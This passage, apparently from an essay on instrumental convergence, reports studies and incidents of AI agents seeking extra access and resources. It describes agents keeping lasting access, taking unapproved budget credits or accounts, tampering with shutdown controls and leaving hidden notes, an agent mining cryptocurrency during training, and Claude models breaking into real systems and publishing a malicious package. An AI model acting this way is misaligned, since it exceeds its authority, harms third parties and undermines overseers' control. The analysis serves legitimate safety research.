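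Some of the powerful tools gave agents access that outlasts the task, which is the kind of extra power most useful for accumulating resources. On a simple average across the eleven models, agents chose lasting access in 29 percent of the scenarios that offered it. The equivalent figures were 38 percent for higher authority and 16 percent for reach across more users or systems. Lasting access was the most common kind of excess for GPT-5.2, at 16.5 percent, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, at 6.6 percent. Each run ended after at most five turns, so no agent could return later and use the access it had kept.

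Convenience also affects how much access agents choose. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose from a library of skills, which are written instructions telling an agent how to do a type of job and what it may access. The broader skills and tools usually required less detail from the agent, such as an account name instead of a list of particular files. Models failed to choose a suitably narrow skill in 35.5 to 52.7 percent of requests, nearly always by choosing something too broad. When a broader option looked quicker or simpler than a series of narrow steps, the failure rate reached 92 percent.

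These rates depend on a strict standard. Li and colleagues never told the models to prefer the narrowest option when choosing a skill, and a person with both a master key and a ring of labeled keys might well use the master key. The results show that models don't avoid extra power by default, which is different from seeking it.

Agents can also fetch more information than they need. A user who asks a banking agent for her balance may find that it has also looked up her recent transactions and card details. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, explain this by comparing two possible mistakes. Let θ be the probability that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool, and c⁺ the cost of using an unneeded one. An agent that minimizes its expected cost will use the tool whenever

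θ × c⁻ > (1 − θ) × c⁺, or θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If leaving out a needed tool is four times as bad as using an unneeded one, the agent should use any tool with more than a 20 percent chance of being needed. If a precise request makes one tool 95 percent likely to be needed and five others 3 percent likely each, the agent uses one tool. If a vaguer request makes the probabilities 60, 30, 25, 10, 5 and 5 percent, it uses three.

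The results fit this account. All seven models called more tools than necessary, averaging about 0.7 extra calls per request. They did almost no excess fetching when requests were precise, but used 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when requests were vague, even though the minimum set of tools was the same. Zhang and colleagues offer the formula as an interpretation, since they did not look inside the models for anything like it.

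This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence on a very small scale. But the access helps only with the current request, so the excess disappears when the user clarifies what she wants.

### Convergent behavior during training

Training reinforces some habits over others, so it could change how strongly a model favors convergent means. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked this in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The researchers gave 16 copies of the 7-billion-parameter version the same 76 prompts, and another AI model judged whether each response expressed convergent reasoning such as avoiding shutdown.

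| Stage of training | Responses with convergent reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The rate then fell by more than half during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, mostly in subjects like mathematics and coding. This counts against the idea that rewarding success always pushes a model toward convergent means, but it is weaker evidence about training on tasks where extra resources would raise the score.

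The test also has no category for gathering resources, so a model could start seeking money much more often without its score changing. The six categories are avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to share people's aims, and deception.

Some of the change in the rate may come from how it was measured. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of responses on average and on 55 percent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later copies reasoned at greater length, some may have been cut off before proposing anything, which would lower their rate. The rate also counts written responses about evading shutdown, not actual attempts.

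### Money and computing power that nobody assigned

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the actions of ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent can submit a job through an account it wasn't assigned, which has a larger computing quota. Other shortcuts involve tampering with shutdown controls or leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

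Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, taking the shortcut in 17 percent of their runs, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. The total includes some permitted shortcuts, because two of the eight versions of each task allowed them.

Agents took the shortcut most often when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved procedure, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish. The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, and telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents mostly left other people's budgets alone when they could finish honestly, which suggests that they took resources as a means to complete the assigned task and had no general tendency to seek them.

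Comparing the two versions that permit the shortcut could show whether any of this was habit, because the shortcut helps in only one of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that an action alone doesn't reveal why a model chose it. They cite earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, and later work that traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

The reported case that looks most like resource accumulation occurred during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an AI agent for programming and other multi-step work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which ROME was being trained. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the alerts kept coinciding with the agent running code. ROME had used graphics processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency,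 and in another instance it had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and its tasks required neither.

The agent probably didn't misread the scope of its task, because nobody would mistake a programming task for a request to mine cryptocurrency. Zeal is also a poor explanation, since mining used computing power without helping to complete the task. The remaining explanation seems to be means-seeking, since money is useful for almost any goal. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools during reinforcement learning.

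The agent may instead have mined cryptocurrency without having any use for the money. Agents try many actions that serve no purpose during reinforcement learning, and this one could have reproduced a pattern from its training text, which probably included descriptions of hijacked servers used for mining. The account of the incident doesn't quote the agent's reasoning, explain whether mining affected its score, or identify who would have received the coins. If the agent had no way to spend them later, mining couldn't have helped it reach another goal. It would help to know whether the agent mined more often as training went on, and whether it ever tried to spend what it earned.

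### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

More is known about the reasoning of several Claude models that broke into real computer systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and they said that the model had no internet access, although a faulty setup had left the connection open.

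In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package in a public software library. It needed an account, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened the account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

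Here an AI agent plainly sought money as a means to a narrow final aim that somebody had assigned, which is close to what step 3 of the argument from organizations requires. That aim also limited how much money it sought. It wanted enough for a phone number, and Anthropic describes no further search for money after the free service made paying unnecessary. An agent accumulating money for later would still have had a use for the cryptocurrency.

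Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. This misreading played some part in the incidents, but zeal may have caused the misreading. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of three of the incidents, which the company then regarded mainly as operational failures. The September assessment is more critical. Anthropic reran parts of the record with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model carried on much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the history were more likely to recognize that the system was real. The model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

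The other incidents had a different mix of causes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had identified as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the company's name was similar to the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it identified the systems as real, but continued in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

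Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task, and found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned one. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly in this case, that the setting was a simulation.

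A company judging its own models has an interest in finding recklessness rather than hidden goals, but Anthropic has given METR, an outside evaluator, wide access to investigate. The assessment also omits an incident that a faulty connection can't explain. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

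Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. Most collections of incidents have no such total, so this is useful evidence that break-ins of this kind were rare. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that kept spare computing power or passwords inside Anthropic's own systems. The team training ROME discovered the mining only because a firewall detected the traffic.
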